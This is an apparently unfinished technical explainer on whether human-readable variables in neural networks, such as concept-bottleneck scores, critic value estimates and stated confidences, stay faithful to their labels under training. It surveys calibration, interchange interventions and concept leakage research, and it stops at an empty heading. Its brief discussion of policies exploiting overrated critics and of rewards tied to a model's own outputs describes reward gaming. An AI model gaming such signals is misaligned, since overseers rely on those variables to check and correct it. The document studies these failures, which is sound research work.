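# Do the readable variables built into neural networks stay faithful when training depends on them?

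## What a readable variable is, and how training presses on it

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and most of what happens in between has no meaning that a person could name. Designers sometimes add designated variables, which are outputs or internal slots with an assigned meaning that people can read. A medical classifier may have to fill in a list of clinical findings before it gives a grade, a game-playing system may estimate the points it will still collect, and a language model may state how likely its answer is to be right. People read these values to check the system, correct it or decide how far to trust it. But training sets the values, and once a loss or a reward depends on them, nothing guarantees that they will keep matching their assigned meaning.

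### Networks, losses and rewards

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before it and turns them into a new list. A head is a small output module attached to a larger shared network. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) gave an image network a head with ten outputs, one for each object count from 1 to 10. Several heads can share one network. In a game-playing network, for example, one head can pick a move while another estimates the final score.

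Training needs a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is on a given example. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope and repeats this many times. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the first phase of training a language model, in which the model receives the opening of a passage, predicts what follows, and is then adjusted slightly to raise the probability of the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next.

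The slopes pass backwards through every value that went into the loss, including any designated variable among them. The parameters that produce that variable then shift in whatever direction lowers the loss. The variable's label affects this calculation only if some term of the loss compares the variable with the labelled fact. Designers can also block the slopes with a stop-gradient, which still lets the variable's value pass forward. Optimization pressure is the push that a loss or reward puts on a variable's values.

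In reinforcement learning there is no correct answer to compare with. The system observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, which is just a number. The policy, written π, is the rule that chooses actions, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. A value function estimates the reward still to come. In the usual notation, which Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also follows, V stands for the value of a state:

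V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s and following π.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s when the first action is fixed at a. Many systems train a policy (the actor) together with a value head (the critic), and the critic's output is a designated variable labeled "expected future reward".

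### Checking a stated probability

Many designated variables are probabilities, and no single outcome can show that a probability was wrong. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model states 0.9 on 50 answers and gets 35 right, then states 0.6 on another 50 and gets 30 right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.1.

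A variable can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If the same model output 0.65 every time, its overall success rate, its calibration error would fall to zero, but the number would no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones.

Proper scoring rules handle this better. A scoring rule grades a stated probability p against the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and it is proper when stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The standard example, in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), among many other places, is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

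q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it vanishes exactly when p = q. The rule is therefore strictly proper, meaning that no other value of p does as well. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the linear score as an example of an improper rule. For a yes-or-no event, this score amounts to |p − y|. With q = 0.7, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. Although the formula looks like a reasonable measure of error, training on it would push a variable labelled "probability" towards false certainty.

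Strictly proper rules also give a better expected score to a forecaster who has more information and makes the best use of it. In the example above, stating 0.7 for one group of answers and 0.6 for the other gives an average Brier score of 0.225, slightly better than the 0.2275 from stating 0.65 for every answer.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when both record the same fair coin toss. The measure is useful here because a variable can carry too much information or too little. In leakage, for example, a concept score holds information beyond what its label means.

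### Two senses of "faithful"

The word "faithful" covers two properties of a designated variable: accuracy, meaning that the variable tracks the fact its label names, and use, meaning that the network's own computation acts on it. Herrmann and Levinstein include both among their criteria for saying that a language model has something like a belief. Interpretability researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition in which a faithful feature accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, which is mostly a matter of use.

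One property can hold without the other. Suppose a network grades arthritis from knee x-rays, and a side head produces a score labelled "bone spur" that the network doesn't use to compute the grade. The score might match the radiologists' labels on every image, yet changing it by hand from 0 to 1 would leave the grade unchanged. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) make this point in *Concept Bottleneck Models* about networks that use human concepts only as an extra training target.

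Suppose instead that the grade depends only on the score, say as three times its value, and that training has shifted the score to respond to narrowing of the joint space, which predicts the grade better. Every change to the score now changes the grade, but a patient with a narrow joint and no spur gets a high "bone spur" score. A doctor who reads only the scores would be misled about the knee. With the side head, the score was accurate but unused, so the doctor would be misled about how the machine reached its grade.

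Similar splits occur inside real networks. Huang and Chang trained their counting network on simple images until it made no errors, then compared what they could decode from its internal states with how those states affected its answers. They decoded the states with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a network's activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the patches containing objects more than 90% of the time, but replacing those activations with ones from a different image had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but transplanting a single object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The same kind of transplant from a three-object image also changed the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3, so the states that determined the output contained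 only a rough version of the count.

Language models can also contain information that they don't use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which, on trials where the model had just answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. Probe accuracy is weak evidence, though, because a probe may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest, and a flexible enough probe can exploit noise (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier and more direct check, amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe relies on and then measures how much performance drops. In those tests, how easily information could be decoded was a poor guide to how much it mattered for the task.

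Researchers identified these states after training, so they are not designated variables. They still show that a variable's accuracy and the network's use of it need separate tests. Held-out labels or a proper score can test accuracy against the world, but testing use requires an experiment on the network.

### The intervention test

An intervention sets a variable by hand, lets the rest of the computation run, and checks whether the output changes as the label implies. A concept bottleneck, a layer of human-labelled concept scores that the prediction must pass through, makes this test easy. In a network that grades x-rays, one part, g, turns the image into scores, and another, f, turns the scores alone into a grade. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite that one score and read the new grade.

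Koh and colleagues stress that the edit changes a value in the network, not the patient's knee. Swelling might be an excellent predictor of arthritis without causing it. Editing the swelling score would then change the predicted grade, but inducing swelling in the patient would not change the disease. They also point out that the test is harder to interpret when the input has a second route to the output, because an edit can then no longer change a single concept in isolation.

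Researchers often cannot tell from a variable's label what number to write in, so they copy the value that the variable takes on another input. This is called an interchange intervention. Sutter, Yao and colleagues illustrate it with addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a one, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If a network stores the carry in some variable, copying that variable from the second sum into the first should produce 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

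The test requires knowing how the output should change. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that this is simple for grammar, where changing a noun from plural to singular inside a language model should change the next verb from "are" to "is". It is harder for beliefs, because a system that informs and one that deceives would both use an accurate belief, with opposite results. A confidence figure raises the same problem, because its label specifies how often the answer should be right but not what the network should do when the figure is low.

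A variable with no fixed place poses a deeper difficulty. An analyst who suspects that a network computes some quantity has to find where it is, usually by training an invertible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates, one of which is supposed to hold the quantity. The analyst swaps that coordinate's value between two inputs, converts the coordinates back to activations, and runs the rest of the network. The result depends on which maps the analyst allows.

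Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any nonlinear map is allowed, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any algorithm for it. The proof needs some mild conditions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every output can be reached from every layer;
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit.

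The reason is that if a layer's activations still determine the whole input, a powerful map can compute the algorithm's answer from them. Since every output is reachable, the map can then set the activations to produce that answer, so a successful match can come from the map's computation rather than the network's. Experiments went further than the theorem. On a task of naming who receives an object in a short story, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy with language models whose parameters were still random and which could not do the task.

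The same paper contains a partial answer: accuracy collapsed when the test stories contained names not used in training the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, base their reply on this kind of generalisation. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some map can match to it, but deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs and after further training, and that is likely only if the map picks out structures native to how the network works. This seems right, though it leaves open which maps to allow in a given case. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to differ between systems and tasks.

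Restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a hypothetical language model with one added neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this neuron with a separate direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined coordinate then makes gender appear to control the verb, which it never does in normal operation. They found the same problem in practice when Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. A simple linear map located a "carry" variable that passed the interchange test well, but deleting the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on the sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model did not need those dimensions, but not quite proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.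 On their account, a variable must pass the interchange test if the model uses it, but passing does not establish that the model uses it.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to designated variables, because designers fix the slot in advance and nobody needs a map to find it. It applies again if editing the slot does nothing and someone responds that the network must hold the labelled quantity elsewhere, in a transformed form. Given enough freedom in choosing the transformation, they can always find one that fits their claim.

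### Five ways training can bear on a variable

Two variables with the same label can be under very different pressure, depending on where they sit in the training procedure.

| How training bears on the variable | Example |
|---|---|
| The task loss flows through it | A network learns bone-spur scores and the arthritis grade computed from them at the same time |
| A policy learns to maximise it | A robot's controller changes until the critic's estimate for its actions is as high as possible |
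| Training scores it against outcomes | A Brier score compares a stated chance of being correct with whether the answer was correct |
| It is itself the reward | A language model earns more reward the more certain its own next-token probabilities are |
| It serves only as a baseline | Training subtracts a value estimate from the reward obtained before it updates the policy |

The x-ray example has the simplest mathematics. When Koh and colleagues train both parts of a concept bottleneck jointly, they minimise

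task loss + λ × concept loss,

where the concept loss compares each score with its human label and λ sets the balance. Each score therefore receives two slopes. One pulls it towards the label. The other pulls it towards whatever value would improve the grade, and the two need not agree.

Maximising a critic's estimates can do harm even when the critic doesn't change, because the policy moves towards actions with high estimates, whether those actions are good or the critic overrates them. If the variable is itself the reward, the network can increase the reward by changing its behaviour or by changing the parameters that produce the variable, and the reward does not distinguish between the two.

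Of the five arrangements, only scoring against outcomes creates a training pressure that inherently depends on the fact named by the variable's label. Even then, the choice of score matters, as the linear rule shows. The same holds for schemes that reward a language model based on the confidence it states.

Training puts the least pressure on a baseline to be accurate. Because a baseline does not depend on the chosen action, subtracting it changes how noisy the policy updates are, but not their average direction. A poor value estimate therefore makes learning slower or less steady, but does not by itself push the policy toward the wrong behavior, so training can still succeed.

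Real systems often combine these arrangements. A critic typically learns from observed rewards, which is a form of scoring, and a policy either maximises the critic's output or uses it as a baseline. An error in the critic's estimate has quite different consequences in these two designs, even though the estimate is labelled "expected future reward" in both.

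## Concept bottleneck classifiers: how task information enters the concept scores

A concept bottleneck forces a prediction to pass through variables that people can read, so whatever the network learns about the task must pass through them too. Older systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way, but Koh and colleagues proposed a general recipe in 2020. The recipe resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and adds a loss that ties each neuron to its concept. As before, g turns an image x into scores ĉ, and f predicts the label y from them. Training requires images that people have annotated with the true concepts c, but the trained network needs only the image.

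### Three training regimes

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. Independent training trains g to predict the annotated concepts and separately trains f on their true values, so f receives g's scores only after training. Sequential training trains g the same way, then freezes it and trains f on g's scores. Joint training trains both parts at once on the combined loss from the x-ray example, task loss + λ × concept loss.

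As λ, the weight on the concept loss, shrinks towards zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose scores have no particular meaning. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, in which the task loss never changes the scores but the label predictor f can learn to use any information they contain. In joint training the task loss can also change the scores themselves, as a reward can when the concept layer is part of a policy.

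The 2020 experiments used two tasks. One was to grade arthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical findings as concepts. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs from the CUB dataset, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species showed.

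| Training | X-ray grade error (root mean square) | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (linear probe) |

On the bird data, joint training closed most of the gap to the ordinary network, with λ set at only 0.01. Concept error did not rise, and Koh and colleagues saw no general trade-off between accurate labels and accurate concepts. Their explanation for the gain was that joint training can modify the concepts to improve task performance. Concept error can stay the same when this happens because it depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls, and a score can move a long way without crossing it.

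### Correct scores that reveal the class

Suppose that half the images in a data set show class A and half show class B, and that one concept is true of every image. The network g gives this concept a score of 0.91 on every image of A and 0.89 on every image of B. With a threshold of 0.5, concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept never varies, so it carries no information about the class, but the score identifies the class of every image. The classifier f can separate the classes by comparing the score with 0.90. If it computes the probability of A as the sigmoid of 1,000 × (ĉ − 0.90), the result is 0.99995 for images of A and 0.00005 for images of B.

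The concept loss barely penalizes this. The standard loss for a true concept is −ln ĉ, which averages 0.10542 over the two groups, compared with 0.10536 if every image scored 0.90. Class information in the scores, however, can lower the task loss from 0.693 (ln 2, the loss from guessing) to almost zero. In the joint loss, λ would have to exceed 11,000 for equal scores of 0.90 to give the lower total. Because the concept is always true, training would push both scores closer to 1, but scores of 0.999 and 0.998 would separate the classes just as well.

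In the same example, a correct edit to the concept score can make a correct prediction wrong. A person who sees that the concept is present in an image of class B might reasonably change its score from 0.89 to 1, but the network would then predict A. The original score was accurate by the ordinary test, but the network was using its second decimal place, which has nothing to do with the concept.

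Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the two usual forms of leakage in terms of mutual information. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for its learned representation and Y for the label. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

so that the score carries more information about the label than the true concept does. In the example the two sides are one bit and zero. Inter-concept leakage occurs when

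I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

so that the score for one concept carries more information about another than the two concepts really share. A "bone spur" score that also tracks narrowing of the joint, beyond the degree to which spurs and narrowing go together in patients, leaks in this second sense.

### Leakage without any pressure from the task

Researchers first blamed joint training for the task information in concept scores, and it seemed natural that a g trained without the task labels would learn only the concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested that idea on an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used MNIST handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and the task was to tell odd from even. The only two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore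 false for every image, so a classifier given their true values could not exceed 50% accuracy.

They trained g first, on the concepts alone, then froze its weights and trained a second network to predict parity from g's two probabilities. Each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The second network reached 69% accuracy on the test images.

A soft score (a probability rather than a 0 or 1) can carry task information because it varies with the image's distance from the boundary that g has drawn for the concept. It therefore reflects where the image lies along the direction perpendicular to that boundary, and images of different digits tend to lie in different places. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the "is a 4" output correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and the "is a 5" output at −0.67. That direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. Even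 meaningless concepts, defined by random planes through the space of images, captured much of the data's structure, and leakage increased with the number of these concepts.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, give a geometric version. If g has a single layer, its score is σ(wᵀx), where w is a list of weights and σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. Because σ gives different outputs for different inputs, any pattern in the data that survives projection onto w also survives in the score. They built a data set of four clusters of points, two for each value of the concept, with one cluster of each pair belonging to each class, so knowing the concept did not help predict the class. Classification was right 49.5% of the time with thresholded scores and 85.6% with raw scores. They also repeated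 the parity test with a simpler classifier that looks up the three most similar training examples, and it was right 50.5% of the time with thresholded scores and 67.3% with raw scores.

Leakage can therefore occur without optimization pressure from the task. In the parity experiment, no loss trained the scores to encode parity, and the scores may have been perfectly good estimates of "is a 4". But even when a score helps predict the label, a reader can't infer that its concept is relevant to the label. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses Parkinson's disease partly from a predicted probability of "increased tremors". That probability could be highly informative in data where tremors themselves had little connection with the disease.

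Joint training adds further pressure for task information to enter the concept scores. In another of their experiments, the label was positive when at least two of three independent quantities were above zero, but the bottleneck had slots for only two of them. A network given only the true signs of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, which is impossible without information about the third quantity. Each of the two scores predicted the third quantity's sign with an AUC of about 0.75, even though that quantity was constructed to be independent of the other two.

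### Measuring leakage, and four of its causes

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two kinds of leakage into scores. Apart from normalisation, concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the average over all concepts of

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y),

and interconcept leakage (ICL) is the average over all pairs of

I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

ICL compares two learned scores with each other, whereas the definition above compares a score with another concept's true value. The two measures predicted well how a network behaves when people edit its concepts.

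Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to several design choices. The most obvious is a small λ, which weakens the concept loss and lets the task loss shape the scores. The example with 0.91 and 0.89 suggests that the concept loss can be too weak even when λ looks large, since tiny differences in a score barely change that loss.

A second cause of leakage is giving each concept more capacity than it needs. Concept embedding models represent a concept with a list of numbers (16 in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments) instead of a single score, which leaves far more room for unrelated information. Parisini and colleagues found substantial leakage in these models with every setting they tried.

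If concepts are missing, so that the annotated ones do not determine the label, the task loss rewards any score that supplies the remaining information. Mahinpei and colleagues saw the same effect with their two slots and three quantities.

The last cause is less intuitive because it can operate even when no concept is missing. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, and f can only compare a weighted sum of the scores with a threshold. No such rule works on the true 0/1 values, but joint training could make one work by adjusting the scores. When both concepts are present, it could give each a score of 0.6. When only one is present, it could give that one 0.99 and the absent one 0.4. When neither is present, it could give each 0.01. The sums are then 1.2, 1.39 and 0.02, so a threshold of 1.3 gives the right label every time. Every score is still on the correct side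 of 0.5, but each concept's score now also depends on whether the other concept is present. A more capable f would fix this, but it would be somewhat harder for people to read.

A subtraction hides some things. By the rules of mutual information, the quantity inside CTL equals

I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ; Y | Ĉᵢ).

I(Ĉᵢ; Y | Cᵢ) is the information the score adds about the label when the true concept is already known. I(Cᵢ; Y | Ĉᵢ) is the information the true concept adds when only the score is known, which is what g lost through its errors. A score that gains as much label information as it loses gets a zero. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) avoids this cancellation by defining leakage as the conditional information I(Y; Ĉ | C) alone, though this is hard to estimate for many concepts at once.

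Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measure something closer to what f could exploit in practice. Their score, LEAK, starts by sorting the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first concept, then the first two, and so on up to all k, they train two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the network's scores. They record how far the scores beat the true values on F1, a standard measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. LEAK averages these gaps, counting negative ones as zero, and divides by the largest average that was possible:

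LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap, 0), where Z = 1 − (average F1 from the true concepts).

The early steps matter most for detecting leakage, because a classifier that sees only the least relevant concepts should do badly. Debole and colleagues trained conventional bottlenecks on expert labels, fitting the concept predictor before the classifier so that the task loss could not affect the concept scores. They still measured leakage of 0.18 on computer-generated 3D shapes, 0.41 on celebrity faces (where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes) and 0.10 on birds. When a model supplied the labels instead of experts, leakage on the faces rose to as much as 0.99.

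The pattern did not hold on the birds, where all four automatically labelled models scored 0.02 or less on LEAK. One of them had an F1 of only 0.27 on the species. Debole and colleagues warn that a network that predicts labels badly will tend to score low on LEAK, since its concept scores cannot predict the labels better than the true concepts do. On the birds, LEAK and label accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97. This is another form of the cancellation problem, and it means that a low LEAK score is reassuring only when the network is also accurate.

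A low figure can also come from a network that ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL for four architectures, each trained once on automatically discovered concepts:

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

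The energy-based model shows almost no leakage by these measures, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore don't explain its predictions.

CTL and LEAK both examine the scores but not f. Independent and sequential training produce the same g, so each measure gives the same leakage figure for both, although an f trained on true concepts cannot have learned what the extra information means. Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) introduced the Irrelevant Concept Contribution score, which examines the decision instead, in *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They define leakage as irrelevant information supporting a decision, and report that image classifiers can match the best published accuracy on common data sets using only relevant concepts that contribute positively. Their score addresses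 how information is used more directly than CTL or LEAK does, but it seems less suited to a relevant concept whose score also reflects something else, such as a "bone spur" score that responds to a narrow joint.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the parity and cluster tests of Lockhart and colleagues, this removed the advantage entirely. But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty, which can be useful. In another of their data sets, points of one class lay where the two values of the concept overlapped, so an uncertain score was a good indicator of that class. Rounding the scores there reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%.

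Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of that loss with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random neurons each time the network runs. They ran g repeatedly on the same image, rounded each result to 0 or 1, and gave f the average. If the concept is clear, nearly every run gives the same result. The method reached 95.2% accuracy on the overlapping data and stayed near chance, at 50.2%, on parity. Averaging the unrounded scores left parity at 64.9%, so the scores have to be rounded before they are averaged. The method needs many runs per image, and on a third data set, where the overlap was only slight, its accuracy was 59.5%, against 99.5% for raw scores. That difference must be partly leakage and partly real uncertainty, but accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

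Rounded scores can also leak task information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more of the structure of the MNIST images than one might expect, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also notes that leakage persists in a weaker form with 0/1 concepts. Leakage can occur through mistakes. If g wrongly reports stripes more often on sparrows than on finches, those mistakes help identify the species.

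Independent training leaves the scores unchanged but prevents f from learning to use their extra information, so Espinosa Zarlenga uses it as the low-leakage baseline. It reduces accuracy modestly when the concepts are sufficient for the task, as in the 2020 experiments, where its error on the birds was 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training. The reduction is severe when concepts are missing, because f has no other information to use.

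Other methods change the training of g. Concept whitening, an older technique, removes correlations between the learned concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each concept from the dimensions assigned to others, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty on how much information passes from the image into the concepts, and reports lower leakage even after removing many concepts from training, without a loss of accuracy. Its evidence comes from two older metrics, OIS and NIS, which are meant to measure unwanted information about other concepts. Parisini and colleagues consider both unreliable as measures of leakage, and Debole and colleagues found no correlation between OIS and LEAK across 75 trained models. A lower OIS is therefore weak evidence that the concept scores hold less information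 about the task, though the penalty may well work.

To keep extra information out of the concept scores, a designer can add a side channel, a set of unlabelled neurons in the bottleneck meant to carry whatever the concepts leave out. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled slot to their two-slot network, that slot did not consistently pick up the missing quantity, and it sometimes carried information about the other two. Ragkousis and Parbhoo similarly object that people cannot easily interpret side channels and that nothing guarantees they stay separate from the labelled concepts.

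Their own method lets some leakage through but makes it visible. They first train a decision tree to predict the label from true 0/1 concepts, so each path is a series of yes-or-no questions about concepts. Some paths end in a group of images that have different labels but that no further question can usefully divide. For each such group, they train a small extra tree that may also use g's probabilities for the concepts already on the path. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must come from the additional information in the probabilities.

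The drop in uncertainty from each new split then measures the leakage at that point. For example, a group of 100 images, half sixes and half eights, has an uncertainty of one bit. If the question "is the probability of a thick stroke above 0.8?" divides it into two groups of 50, each with 45 of one digit and 5 of the other, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the score has leaked about 0.53 bits. Someone reading the tree can see which images were affected and decide whether to accept the split, but the tree doesn't show which feature of the image raised the probability. Ragkousis and Parbhoo calibrate the probabilities first, so that 0.8 can at least be read as a degree of confidence. After joint training, even that reading is doubtful, because the task loss has influenced the probabilities.

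### The case for keeping some leakage

All of these remedies assume that leakage is a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this assumption makes sense only if the annotated concepts are complete, meaning that they contain everything in the image that bears on the label, or

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

In practice, the annotated concepts rarely cover everything a task needs, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A network that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must either get that information some other way or do badly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong et al., 2026) reports that bottlenecks with concepts chosen beforehand often perform much worse than ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage.

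Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes a kind of leakage to aim for, called benign leakage. It requires each concept's representation to divide into a part C̄ᵢ, which an edit changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which an edit leaves alone. Two conditions apply:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". The editable part contributes what the true concept would contribute, no more and no less.

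To encourage this, training adds a term L_int, the task loss that the network incurs when every concept slot already holds its true value. The reasoning for sufficiency is short. If edits are localised, the edited bottleneck consists of the true concepts C and the residual R, and the lowest task loss that any f can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the label,

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

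The data fix H(Y | C), so the only way to lower the loss further is to put more of the information about Y that C lacks into R. The proof assumes localisation rather than proving it. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation emerges anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the slot where training keeps writing it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. Some experiments support this hypothesis.

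The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.61% of the birds. A hybrid network, with 500 unlabelled neurons beside the 22 concept scores and L_int in its loss, identified 73.31%. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent network's, with an average AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. The hybrid also identified more birds as the experimenter replaced concept scores with their true values. After several replacements, it was more accurate than the independent network with all 22 scores replaced.

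This is a strong result for someone who wants correct predictions and the ability to improve them. It also disproves the general claim that leakage makes editing useless. On the reduced set of concepts, several leaky designs, including the large hybrid, gained nothing from edits without L_int but did gain once it was added. On the full set of 112 attributes, these designs all gained from edits even without L_int.

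The hybrid makes it harder for a reader to learn why the network made a prediction. Much of its 26-percentage-point advantage must come from neurons that have no labels, and the 22 scores don't show what those neurons contributed. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but replies that the same is true of any network with incomplete concepts, leaky or not. This reply conflates two different gaps. When concepts are missing, the scores of an independently trained network don't determine which bird is in the photograph, and the network makes more mistakes. But they do determine what the network will predict, because f has no other input, and a reader can follow the calculation from the scores to the answer. The hybrid's prediction also depends on the unlabeled neurons, so a reader can follow only part of the calculation.

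Espinosa Zarlenga also compares the input weights of the hybrid and independent networks. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights were the same in both networks, close to the 4.45 for two independent networks with different random starting points. Without L_int, the average was 2.01. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its labelled concepts much as a network with no other inputs does. However, the other 500 inputs may still have a large effect on the prediction. Many small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the unlabelled neurons are not confined to the range from 0 to 1, so even a small weight on one of them may change the prediction a lot.

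Success under editing also needs careful interpretation, because L_int trains the network on nearly the same test that it later passes. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with no concept loss, overwriting 22 ordinary neurons in a late layer with the true concept values during training and penalising the resulting task errors. The finished network became more accurate when someone wrote true concepts into those neurons, but without editing, the neurons matched the concepts with an average AUC of only 80.79%. Rising accuracy under editing therefore shows that the later layers use supplied values properly, but the network's own values in the same slots can still be noticeably worse.

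Much of the disagreement depends on where the extra information is stored. The hybrid has separate neurons for it, so the 22 scores need not carry it and editing them does not erase it. When a single number holds both the concept and the extra information, replacing it with the true value destroys the extra information, as in the example with 0.91 and 0.89. In Espinosa Zarlenga's own results on a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained single-number bottlenecks with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before any edits, but their accuracy at first fell as correct concept values replaced the scores. Leakage is thus much easier to defend when the extra information is kept beside a readable variable than when it is hidden inside one.

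Task information can cause problems even when it is kept in a separate, unlabelled part of the network. Critics have also argued that leakage helps networks learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data by accident, and that it can make edits unreliable when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga considers these concerns legitimate and does not try to refute them, arguing that shortcuts affect every type of neural network. But a bottleneck was supposed to let a person catch shortcuts. If the unlabelled part of an arthritis network had learned to recognise the scanner of a hospital that treats severe cases, a radiologist could check and correct all ten clinical findings and the scanner would still influence the grade.

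## Concept layers inside reinforcement-learning policies

A concept layer can also be part of a policy, which then has the form π(s) = f(g(s)). The function g turns an observation, often a game screen, into concept scores such as "ball position" or "door open", and f computes an action from those scores alone.

Training a policy differs from training a classifier in two ways. Nobody labels the correct action, so the task pressure on the scores comes from reward, which is noisy and may arrive long after the action that led to it. And while a classifier's training images stay the same however the network changes, a policy's actions determine which states come next, so any change in f changes the inputs on which g has to be accurate.

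### Adding a concept loss to a reward loss

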